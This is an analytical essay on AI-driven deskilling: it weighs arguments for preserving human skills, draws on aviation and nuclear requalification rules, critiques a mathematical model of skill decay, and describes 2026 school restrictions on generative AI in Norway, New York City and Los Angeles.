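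Preserving skills could help people steer institutions deliberately. Citizens who can follow a budget and officials who can draft a law unaided are better able to notice that an institution has stopped serving them and to run it differently. But skill alone would not make the institution need them. A union of skilled clerks has little to bargain with if AI can do their work throughout a strike. Their skill gives them leverage only if somebody depends on their work, or if the public could realistically manage without the AI.

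A law could create some dependence on people by requiring human work. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a limit the more value it sacrifices, and countries that accept the loss may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the whole scenario too passive. In it, each change reinforces the decline, and society ends up "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". Jedlička expects conflict, mobilisation and changes of attitude to redirect events. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might notice and resist, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. They therefore disagree with Jedlička about how strong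 the resistance would be, and history can't settle the question because AI may replace so much human work. Jedlička's criticism is no reason to avoid intervening, since rules against enfeeblement would themselves be resistance.

### Autonomy

Human skills are useful for backup and oversight because machines are imperfect, but a defender of autonomy can object to delegation even when the machine works perfectly.

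*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, starts from a contrast. There seems to be nothing wrong with relying on a pocket calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner. There does seem to be something wrong with relying on a language model to choose whom to date, or to write one's first academic essay. The proposed explanation is that some skills are fundamental because they make up human autonomy:

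1. People should be able to govern their own lives, both individually and together.
2. Doing so consists partly in exercising certain skills.
3. People who hand the exercise of these skills to AI will lose them.
4. So people should keep exercising these skills themselves, whatever else they delegate.

The abstract lists the general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills needed for democratic decision-making, and capacities that AI can't simulate, such as moral cognition. The last item seems the weakest. People can ask a chatbot for moral advice whether or not it has moral cognition, and a list that depends on what AI can't do may need to be revised often.

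The abstract lists four arguments for the view without explaining them. The argument from unhealthy dependence is presumably that someone who can't make decisions without an AI system is at the mercy of whoever supplies it. The second argument is based on a hypothetical electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that could disable electronic devices over a wide area. This looks like the backup argument applied to a whole society, and by itself it might favour growing food over writing essays. It supports the fundamental skills mainly because the survivors would still have to make decisions together.

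The argument from autonomy applies even if losing a skill leads to no disaster. If it matters that people direct their own lives, a life directed by a machine lacks something, even if the machine directs it well. In the ethics of childhood, the right to an open future means that adults shouldn't close off a child's options before the child is old enough to choose among them. A pupil who never learns to form an argument has lost options without having decided to give them up.

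A critic can reply that delegating is also an exercise of autonomy. People who follow their doctor's advice, or let their spouse plan the holidays, still govern their own lives. Forcing them to decide everything themselves would override a choice they made. The best answer is probably that delegating a decision is different from losing the ability to decide what to delegate. Autonomy would then require basic competence, but not constant practice of every skill. This makes the autonomy argument more convincing for children than for adults, most of whom had a chance to develop the skill first.

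### Flourishing

Ferdman goes further and holds that certain capacities are worth having for their own sake. They include thinking, creating, forming relationships and willing, which means making an effort and persevering. (Ferdman also counts physical capacities but sets them aside.) The underlying theory, developmental perfectionism, descends from Aristotle. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement because of the abilities that go into the climb, so arriving by helicopter doesn't have the same value. The argument runs as follows:

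1. A good human life consists partly in developing and using the core capacities.
2. People develop them through long practice, usually with other people who value them too.
3. AI can remove the occasions for practice and discourage people from finding others.
4. So society should maintain surroundings in which people do develop these capacities.

Ferdman calls surroundings that stifle the capacities "capacity-hostile environments". The phrase shifts attention from people's character to what their surroundings encourage. Only "virtuous superheroes" would keep resisting a tool that is always available and always offers to do more. In the talk *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, Ferdman therefore favours regulation against such environments.

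Some delegation is acceptable under the theory, since someone who lets an assistant organise their calendar may use the same capacities elsewhere. Ferdman worries about the cumulative effect when one assistant becomes a secretary, companion, moral adviser and life coach. A user who asks it for a plan to find a soulmate may become a plan-follower instead of a plan-former. Ferdman considers this a loss even if the plan is good and fits the user's values, because the user has done less of the thinking and willing.

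Rousse would call a perfectly competent person enfeebled if nothing mattered to them. Rousse treats caring as a set of four skills. Receptivity is being moved by something before calculating its usefulness, as people are when they fall in love. Articulation is turning a vague concern into words that others can act on. Rousse's example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women organise against a wrong they had found hard to name. The other two skills are committing oneself without guarantees and coordinating with others through requests and promises. AI can take away occasions to practise all four, for instance by drafting a person's arguments before the person has worked out what they think.

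But caring isn't always good. Rousse acknowledges that drug cartels care about their operations, so caring also needs ethical limits. The capacities on Ferdman's list are so general that almost any activity can be replaced with another that exercises the same capacity, which makes it hard to show that a particular use of AI does harm. There is also little direct evidence, because experiments have mostly tested narrower abilities. The nearest result may be that people gave up sooner on problems after losing access to a chatbot, but this measures effort over a few minutes rather than character. Finally, many people reject the idea that a state should promote one view of the good life.

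### Five cases

Applying the arguments to the same five skills makes the differences easier to see.

| Skill | Backup | Oversight | Autonomy | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Hardly; calculators are everywhere | Enough to notice an absurd total | The basics | Hardly |
| Map reading | For rescuers, sailors and soldiers | Hardly; travellers find out when they are lost | Hardly | Disputed |
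| Reading a medical scan | Enough specialists to cover an outage | Yes, for those who check the AI | Not for patients | Hardly; other work could replace it |
| Writing a first essay | Hardly | Yes, if judging arguments takes practice in making them | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a partner | No | No; there is no independent answer to check | Yes | Yes |

The case for protecting arithmetic skills depends on age. Osano argues that young children build number sense by calculating in their heads, so a calculator would remove the work that teaches them. University students already have number sense and lose no conceptual understanding by using a calculator. A rule limiting calculators could therefore make sense for eight-year-olds but be pointless for adults.

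People who agree that flourishing matters disagree about whether map reading is worth protecting. Fricker counts navigation among the core skills important for well-being. On Ferdman's theory, someone who follows a phone's directions on a walk may lose nothing important if the rest of their life gives them enough to work out for themselves. But Ferdman also includes navigation among the everyday activities that, if automated together, could leave people with too little practice.

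Unlike choosing a partner, reading medical scans is a skill worth protecting for safety rather than for autonomy or flourishing. When AI misses a tumour, the error isn't obvious, so a hospital has a strong reason to keep people who can find one unaided. Patients need a say in their treatment to be autonomous, but they don't need to read the scan. A doctor who no longer reads scans might flourish just as well by spending more time with patients. If AI became so reliable that human checks added nothing, there would be little reason to preserve this skill except as a backup during outages.

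Better AI wouldn't remove the objection to letting it choose our partners. Suppose an app could match couples who stayed together longer than couples who chose each other. Its users would have lost nothing that matters for backup or oversight. Under the fundamental skills approach, it would still be objectionable that they had let a machine make one of the central decisions of their lives. Rousse would add that people who choose from a list of suitable candidates get less practice at being struck by someone they weren't looking for.

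Every reason except backup supports having pupils write their first essays themselves, but the case is much weaker for a civil servant's five-hundredth memo. Each pupil has to do the writing, because having a few of them write essays wouldn't protect the rest of the class. A hospital, by contrast, can protect its patients by keeping a few people who are practised at reading scans on every shift.

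## Required practice without AI

When a hospital's AI reads each scan first, it becomes harder to keep radiologists on every shift who are practised at reading scans themselves. A required practice rule goes beyond urging radiologists to stay sharp and makes them do a set share of their work, or a periodic exercise, without AI. Whoever writes the rule has to decide who must practise, what they must practise, how often, and how to check that they can still do the work.

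Suppose the hospital puts six of its twenty radiologists in a reserve. Each of the six reads one scan in five without AI, and a computer picks those scans at random so nobody can save the easy ones for practice. Twice a year they read a set of old scans with known diagnoses, and anyone who misses too many tumours retrains under supervision. These numbers are invented, and the right ones are hard to determine. Airlines have the longest experience with the problem, because their pilots have worked alongside capable automation for decades.

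### What aviation regulators require

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, sent them a safety alert titled *Manual Flight Operations*. It reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and warned that pilots who use automatic systems continuously could become slower to recover an aircraft that gets into trouble. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low.

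A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), is more specific, recommending that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps entire flights. The captain decides when this is appropriate, after considering factors such as weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. It repeated this advice in its current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022).

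None of this binds the airlines. The FAA's *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* describes a safety alert as an information tool that may contain recommendations, and the 2022 guidance does not have "the force and effect of law". The European regulator's bulletin, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), likewise states, "Recommendations are not mandatory." The FAA did not know how airlines had responded to the 2017 alert, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* announced plans for a survey to find out.

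American airlines do have to follow a narrower rule about simulators. The *Pilots* section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires each pilot to complete certain exercises in an advanced flight simulator every 24 months. They include flying slowly under manual control, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, flying a departure and arrival by hand, and recovering from a full stall. Pilots must also practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. An airline that can't get enough simulator time may ask to use another method for up to a year.

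Aviation is only a partial precedent for required practice, because regulators require pilots to rehearse particular manoeuvres but leave everyday practice to airlines and captains. Some airlines offer little of it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade article, describes a survey of just over twenty airlines. Most respondents favoured practising manual flying on ordinary flights, but they disagreed about making any of it mandatory. Some said that many airlines discourage or prohibit such practice. Others said that pilots avoid it because they fear that flight-monitoring software will flag their mistakes, and that the least experienced pilots practise least.

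### What pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who had on average nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. In a simulator, the pilots flew with different amounts of automation. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two said that they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make.)

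The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them. Without the flight computer, they had to keep track of their position and work out what came next. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant navigational error. Six failed to fly the published heading after aborting the landing. When Casner and colleagues made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

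Training for such failures didn't seem to help. Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. They also found that pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight made more navigational errors. Pilots might therefore keep some skills by actively following the automation, though people find it hard to concentrate on a system that rarely fails.

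The study was small, and Casner and colleagues had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so it doesn't directly show a decline. But its results are consistent with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which people trained to fly by instruments kept most of their manual control after four months without flying, while their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. If the same is true of other work, surgeons may need less practice to maintain their manual skills than radiologists need to maintain their judgment.

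The German paper *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains strayed outside the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made about three landings in the previous month and the first officers about seventeen. Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, which had not been enough to keep all the captains within the limits.

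The captains were also about twenty years older, flew a much larger aircraft and had spent their latest simulator sessions more on making decisions than on flying by hand. Any of these differences could explain part of the result. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) addressed some of them by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Recent practice predicted manual skill better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend suitable training for long-haul crews, or letting them fly short routes more often.

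Pilots can overestimate how well they fly without automation. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to perform five basic manoeuvres without it, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Haslbeck and colleagues report that these pilots had rated their own skills higher than their performance justified. Radiologists might likewise overestimate how well they can work without AI, so a hospital that relied on asking them might be falsely reassured.

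These studies make it likely that regular practice preserves skill and that occasional simulator sessions are a poor substitute. They don't show that a rule requiring practice works, because none of them compared airlines with and without one.

### Testing and requalification

Rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires every licensed operator to requalify in continuous cycles of no more than two years. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. To keep a licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before they can return to the job.

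These rules fit the problem well, although the Commission did not write them to counter automation. Most operators will never face a serious accident, just as most radiologists will seldom have to manage without AI if their system is reliable. The shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, and the tests check abilities that operators may never use on an ordinary shift. A hospital that counted only hours of practice would miss a radiologist who practises carelessly. If it relied only on tests, radiologists could cram for the examination and then forget what they learned.

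The test has to be unpredictable. The FAA notes that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are "well-known and repetitive" and may not measure skill outside them. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as having a pilot begin a visual approach from twenty miles out without the usual guidance. An equivalent test for radiologists would use new scans each time, with rare conditions and healthy patients in roughly the proportions they would see during an outage.

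*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgical training follow aviation's example by deliberately maintaining surgeons' ability to work without AI and assessing it periodically. But the studies of pilots don't show how much practice would be enough for surgeons.

### A model of practice and forgetting

The most direct attempt to calculate the effect of a practice rule is *The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Park, Kim and Han. Their model follows two quantities. One is human capability, $H$, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). The other is the delegation rate, $D$. Capability changes according to

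$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D.$$

The first term represents learning, and $\alpha$ sets its speed. People learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, $1-D$. The factor $H+\varepsilon$ makes learning slow for people with little skill to build on, and $1-H$ slows it again as they approach mastery. The small constant $\varepsilon$, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning.

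The second term represents forgetting, at a speed set by $\beta$. People forget faster the more they delegate, and don't forget at all if they delegate nothing. More skilled people have more to lose, which is why $H$ appears in this term too.

Delegation responds to the quality of the AI, $K$, which the model puts on the same scale as human capability:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H) + \delta\bar{D}\right].$$

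The factor $D(1-D)$ keeps the delegation rate between 0 and 1. If the AI is better than the person, $K-H$ is positive and the person delegates more. The second term in the brackets is social pressure, which grows with the average delegation rate, $\bar{D}$. This pressure always pushes delegation up, so people take work back only if they are better than the AI by enough to outweigh it. The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the strength of the two influences.

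Together, the equations can produce a vicious circle. When AI improves, people delegate more and practise less. Their skill falls, which widens the gap between them and the AI, so they delegate still more. A practice rule interrupts this by limiting $D$, regardless of how much people want to delegate.

A simplified case shows how much the limit matters. Suppose that delegation stays fixed and $\varepsilon$ is zero. Skill stops changing when learning and forgetting are equal:

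$$\alpha H(1-H)(1-D) = \beta H D.$$

Dividing both sides by $H$ and rearranging gives the level at which it settles:

$$H = 1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

Suppose people forget a fifth as fast as they learn, so $\beta/\alpha = 0.2$. If they delegate 80 percent of their tasks, $D/(1-D)$ is 4 and skill settles at $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If they delegate 60 percent, $D/(1-D)$ is 1.5 and skill settles at 0.7. Doubling the work they do themselves, from 20 to 40 percent, therefore more than triples their skill. Above about 83 percent delegation, forgetting outpaces learning at every level of skill, and skill falls to zero.

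The effect of such a rule depends heavily on the ratio of forgetting to learning. For their sensitivity tests, Park and colleagues use a baseline learning rate of $\alpha = 0.05$ and a forgetting rate of $\beta = 0.03$, a ratio of 0.6. In the simplified case, skill falls to zero once people delegate more than 62.5 percent of tasks. If people delegated every task the rule allowed, keeping 20 percent of tasks free of AI would preserve no skill, and keeping 40 percent free would leave skill at only 0.1.

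### What a practice rule does in the simulations

Park and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 people whose delegation could change over time. They set AI capability at 0.9 and people's starting capability at about 0.8, and ran each practice rule 50 times.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Final capability | Increase over no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% |
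| 30% | 0.418 | 163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% |

The abstract highlights the third row: people who must do 20 percent of their tasks without AI keep 92 percent more capability than people with no rule. But people with no rule lose nearly all of theirs. Under the 20 percent rule, capability is 0.305, more than 60 percent below where it started. That is well below 0.5, which Park and colleagues mark as the threshold for resilience, and barely above 0.3, which they use elsewhere as the line for collapse. Only the 40 percent rule, equivalent to two days in a five-day week, leaves capability above 0.5. The simulations therefore don't support the paper's claim that a 20 percent rule preserves the majority of human capability.

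Even these results may be too favourable for current AI. Park and colleagues converted benchmark scores into values of $K$ and got 0.96 for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They report no practice rules for AI that capable. Without a rule, human capability is 0.162 when $K$ is 0.90 but only 0.045 when $K$ is 0.95, so a practice rule would have more decline to prevent at the higher value.

Park and colleagues say that one AI-free day a week would reduce productivity by about 20 percent on that day, or the week's output by 4 percent. They do not derive the figure or give a source for it. It also fits poorly with the rest of the model. If output were proportional to capability, someone with a capability of 0.305 who had to work without an AI with a capability of 0.9 would lose about two thirds of the day's output. People who had kept more of their skill would lose less.

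One objection is that people who delegate one skill can spend the time on another. Park and colleagues test this with an extension to two skills. If AI takes over the first skill and people leave the saved time unused, the first skill collapses and the second stays the same. If they put all the saved time into the second skill, their average capability rises modestly above its starting level. But if AI is good at both, both skills collapse however people divide their time.

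The extension answers the objection only if people have no third skill to turn to. Workers who gave up hand calculation moved to different tasks, including some that had not existed before. But as AI becomes good at more things, people have fewer skills to turn to, so the experience with earlier machines offers only limited reassurance.

### How far to trust the numbers

The FAA advises against practice quotas unless scientific evidence supports them. Park and colleagues treat the FAA's alerts as a mandatory practice policy, although the alerts are voluntary and the 2017 alert contains this advice against quotas. Their model could supply the missing evidence if its numbers were reliable, but its calibration is weak.

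Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting from one result in each of four fields: mathematics lessons in Turkey, colonoscopy in Poland, satellite navigation and aviation. Fitting one unknown to one result always works, so the good fit is no evidence for the model, as they more or less concede. The Turkish result doesn't measure forgetting, because nobody showed that the students had lost anything they once knew.

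The aviation estimate has a similar problem. Park and colleagues assume that pilots' capability fell by 38 percent over about 240 months because 38 percent of them failed a test of awareness. The figure appears to come from the study by Casner and colleagues, in which six of 16 pilots flew the wrong heading. Six pilots failing one item doesn't mean that the average pilot has lost 38 percent of their ability, especially when the same pilots handled the controls fairly well.

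The model's main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model reproduces the scores closely ($R^2 = 0.946$). But it uses the share of people online as a stand-in for delegation, and the data end before chatbots were in wide use. Scores may have fallen in well-connected countries for many other reasons, and Park and colleagues accept that they can't establish the cause.

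The learning rate is also uncertain in the PISA fit, with a best estimate of 0.013 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.038. In the simplified case, skill disappears once delegation exceeds $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the forgetting rate. With the fitted forgetting rate of 0.004, that threshold could be anywhere from 67 to 90 percent. A rule that guaranteed 20 percent practice would allow up to 80 percent delegation, so it could save some of the skill or none of it.

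Park and colleagues are more cautious about their best-known result, that capability drops most steeply in their simulations when AI capability reaches about 0.85. They call this threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" and say nobody has yet observed it. They think existing evidence supports the rates of decay but not the sudden collapse or the difficulty of recovery.

Their own equation casts doubt on part of the claim about recovery. In the supplement, they calculate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to get back to half capability, even if they gave up AI completely. But learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation with their values of $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives

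$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx 92.$$

This is close to the 77.8 units reported in the main text, and less than half the length of the paper's 200-step simulations. It may still be a long time, depending on how long a unit lasts, but it is not the near-permanent loss that the larger figure implies.

The model is most useful for comparing rules. It gives a clear reason to expect that a little practice will do little for people who delegate nearly everything else, and that the right amount of practice depends on how quickly they forget. A hospital can't use it to decide whether its radiologists should read one in five scans without AI or two in five.

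### A model in which AI can also build skill

In Park and colleagues' equations, delegation can only reduce capability, so delegating nothing always preserves the most skill. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, AI can help as well as harm. The model includes fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they build up through learning. Each ability supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken that support. AI can also change how well people maintain each ability by itself.

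In one example, AI directly weakens reasoning by an amount $n$, but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge by an amount $p$. If $p$ is less than $n$, reasoning and knowledge both end up lower than they would be without AI. If $p$ is between $n$ and about $1.89n$, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. Above that, the additional knowledge strengthens reasoning enough that both rise. With $n$ at 0.5, reasoning falls by 5.8 points on a scale like that of an IQ test when $p$ is 0.25, and rises by 2.3 points when $p$ is 1.2.

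Collapse is also possible in this model, but only under particular conditions, such as when AI greatly reduces how much reasoning contributes to knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues chose a range of possible effects for AI instead of estimating them from data, and they did not test a practice rule. Their results therefore show that the pessimism of Park and colleagues follows partly from the form of the equations, but can't show that it is excessive.

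If some uses of AI build skill, banning it completely on certain days would remove those uses along with the harmful ones. The hospital could instead have its reserve radiologists record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. They would practise the whole task unaided and could then learn from any tumour they had missed. The patient would still benefit from the AI, which would avoid the worst drawback of practising on real patients. This would take more of the radiologists' time than reading every scan with AI.

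### AI-free days and drills

An office could more easily adopt an AI-free day. Everyone can understand the rule, and a manager can enforce it by switching off the software. But the day is only useful if people spend it on work they would otherwise delegate to AI.

A firm whose analysts delegate all their analysis to AI might introduce two AI-free days a week, expecting them to do 40 percent of it unaided. In the simplified case with $\beta/\alpha = 0.2$, their skill would settle at 0.7. But if the analysts find the work slow without AI, they may postpone half of the analysis due on those days and catch up on email instead. They would still be following the rule, but they would do only 20 percent of their analysis unaided, so their skill would settle at 0.2 and most of the benefit would be lost.

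The firm could prevent this by requiring staff to do a share of each important task without AI, instead of working without it for a number of days. It could also pick the tasks at random, as in the hospital example. Some people would still cheat, as some participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, and an employer can't easily stop staff from using a chatbot on their own phones.

Closer monitoring may discourage useful practice. Pilots who worry about flight-monitoring software avoid the practice that would improve their flying, and analysts might likewise choose the safest approach if every mistake on an AI-free task counted against them. It would be better to separate practice from assessment. Managers could leave practice mistakes out of performance reviews and check a few times a year whether people can do unfamiliar work unaided. Analysts who practiced without real effort should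 eventually do poorly on these tests.

Drills are different because they prepare an organisation for a particular emergency. A hospital might switch off its AI without warning for a few hours, with a senior doctor ready to switch it back on if patients were at risk. Staff would find out whether they had enough qualified readers, whether they knew which cases to put first and whether the old software still worked. Park and colleagues recommend "fire drills" of this kind. In their simulations with AI capability at 0.9, people ended up 2.7 times as capable when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time as when it was always available.

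However, normal drills take up far less than a quarter of the time. If people delegate 80 percent of their work and have one AI-free day per 250 working days, their skill under the simplified formula is about 0.22, compared with 0.20 without that day. An annual drill can reveal that a hospital has lost the ability to cope without AI and fix problems such as a missing telephone list, but it will hardly maintain anyone's skill at reading scans.

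Both AI-free days and drills also assume that people have a skill to maintain. Casner and colleagues make the same assumption when they recommend more practice for pilots, all of whom learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. One unaided scan in five might keep an experienced radiologist competent, but a junior who has always worked with AI would first need to learn how to read scans unaided. In Park and colleagues' model, someone with a capability of 0.05 learns less than a quarter as fast as someone at 0.5 from the same amount of practice.

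## Limits on AI for people who are still learning

A practice rule comes too late to prevent never-skilling. Preventing it requires an earlier limit that keeps AI away while a person is learning and loosens once they have the skill. Schools are the obvious place to start. Norway, New York City and Los Angeles all restricted pupils' use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year.

### Norway

Norway's limits loosen with age. According to Ammon News' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), pupils aged 6 to 13 should generally not use AI from late August. Those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and those aged 17 to 19 should learn to use it well to prepare for work and further study. Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils’ use of AI* adds that teachers of the middle group must first gain the necessary expertise. Schools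 can make exceptions for pupils who need AI tools as part of adapted education.

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre's reason was that AI makes young children more likely to skip important steps in learning. The education minister had already made a similar case in a letter to the Norwegian parliament, Stortinget. Primary pupils are still learning to read, write and calculate, the minister wrote, and still developing concentration and ideas of their own. The letter also said that municipalities find the matter hard to handle alone. Earlier guidance, Utdanningsdirektoratet's *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI*, had left it to them and other school owners to judge whether to offer pupils AI. (Utdanningsdirektoratet is the national education directorate.)

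The government was also worried about falling standards. Utdanningsdirektoratet cites a national audit that found many pupils finish lower secondary school without adequate reading, writing and arithmetic. That is a reason to protect basic skills, but it is weak evidence about the effects of AI, since Norwegian test scores were falling before chatbots were widely used.

The government ordered national recommendations to limit AI, so newspapers overstated the measure a little when they called it a ban. The limit doesn't appear among the new school regulations for August 2026 in Eurydice's *National Reforms in School Education*, a European Union overview, and therefore depends on municipalities and schools to carry it out. Since 1 August, the curriculum has required particular caution with digital devices in the first four years, and devices must not dominate teaching, according to Utdanningsdirektoratet's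 *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn*. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* reports that the government also plans to make municipalities provide physical teaching materials.

### New York City and Los Angeles

New York City has a firmer rule, a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool through eighth grade, which most finish at 13 or 14, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It affects nearly 600,000 children, about two thirds of the city's enrolment. High schools may use AI in five pilots, which are open to at most 50,000 students and require a trained teacher in the room. One of the tools, Edia, coaches students through mathematics step by step for up to 20 minutes a week. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are banned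 in every grade.

In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the head of New York City Public Schools writes that students need to "work through difficulty", and the school system's policy warns that generative AI makes it easier to skip thinking they should do themselves. City officials also mention safety, bias, wrong answers and the value of human contact, but these are separate concerns, since even a safe and accurate chatbot could write a child's essay.

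The moratorium doesn't apply to assistive technology in a disabled student's individual plan, which the law requires the district to provide. Students learning English keep the tools they need, and high school students on vocational courses may use AI under supervision. Teachers can plan lessons with AI but can't grade with it. The district enforces these rules mainly by requiring staff to approve software before any child uses it. So far, that review covers privacy and security but not whether a tool helps students learn.

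The Los Angeles school district has the broadest rule but gives the weakest reason for it. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that software now blocks generative AI on all student laptops and tablets. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction would last while the district reviewed safeguards and the use of AI in teaching. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after taking lessons in digital citizenship and reviewing the district's responsible-use policy. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators made the change on their own authority after the board voted to limit screen time, and that board members first heard of the change at a committee meeting. Teachers may still use AI. The district has no policy yet for students' own devices, although it can track what students do while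 logged in to a school account.

| Age of pupil | Norway | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Generally no AI | No AI | No AI on district devices |
| 15 | Cautious use under supervision | Approved pilots and vocational courses only | No AI on district devices |
| 17 | Should learn to use it well | Approved pilots and vocational courses only | No AI on district devices |

The two American rules may not last. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recalls in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were already easing those restrictions by the following summer. This time, though, organised groups of parents and teachers would probably resist a reversal.

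### Countries that start early

Denmark has taken a different approach from its neighbour. Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025) describes national recommendations that encourage schools to use generative AI to support learning in primary and lower secondary education. But *Anbefalinger om brug af generativ AI i undervisningen i folkeskolen* (2025), from the responsible agency, Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet, asks schools not to read the recommendations as being for or against AI. It explains that most schools had already begun using generative AI and needed support in doing so thoughtfully.

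The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that public schools would teach AI as a subject from kindergarten upwards, to prepare children for a future in which AI is everywhere. This conflicts with Norway's approach less than it seems to, because a school could teach children about AI and still keep chatbots out of the writing class. Six-year-olds who learn that a computer can mistake a muffin for a dog still do all their own reading practice. Denmark's policy differs more from Norway's, because it covers AI as a tool for schoolwork as well as a topic.

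### The argument from sequence

The Norwegian rule and much of New York's rest on the idea that a person must have a skill before it is safe to delegate it. A pupil learns to build an argument by writing bad ones and fixing them. If a chatbot writes the essay, the pupil hands in something decent but misses the practice. The pupil also can't tell whether the essay is any good, because judging an argument takes some of the same ability as making one. Later lessons, such as weighing two historians' accounts of a war, then require a skill the pupil doesn't have. An adult who learned to write long ago runs less risk by letting a chatbot draft letters, because they can recognise a weak draft and could probably get back into practice faster than a beginner could learn.

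The claim about missed practice has the best support, from the Turkish classroom experiment and some of the studies in the Stanford review. But that evidence comes largely from high school and college students, who are older than most of the children covered by the Norwegian and New York bans. On the mathematics platform discussed earlier, time spent on word problems fell by almost a third among high school students but hardly at all among fifth graders. New York has imposed its strictest rule on the ages at which researchers have measured the least harm. The rule could still be right, because fifth graders may not have been using chatbots much, and a child who misses the basics has more to lose. This argument for the age limit is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of young children.

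The argument also assumes that a skill lasts once formed, but it doesn't in the simplified model of practice and forgetting from the previous section. If people delegate the same share of their tasks, their capability settles at the same level whether they start at 0.05 or 0.9, so keeping AI away from them at first would only postpone the loss. In the full model, more skilled people increase their delegation more slowly, but they still keep increasing it unless they are better than the AI. Limits for learners therefore work best for skills that people go on using anyway, such as reading. Other skills would need some required practice later.

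Taken strictly, the argument supports limits based on skill rather than age. A fifteen-year-old in a first Spanish class is as much a beginner as a six-year-old learning to read. Schools can check a pupil's age more easily than their level in each skill, which is a fair reason to base a general rule on age. Teachers of older pupils would still need to keep AI out of some beginners' lessons.

### Testing the argument on familiar cases

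Calculators fit the argument well, since pupils mostly learned arithmetic before they were allowed to stop doing it by hand. Spelling checkers are less straightforward. A checker that underlines a word and leaves the child to correct it gives feedback, which may help the child learn. If it silently replaces the word, the child doesn't learn from the mistake. It also matters how much other learning depends on the skill. A poor speller with a good checker can still learn to write a persuasive letter, but a pupil who can't read will struggle in nearly every subject.

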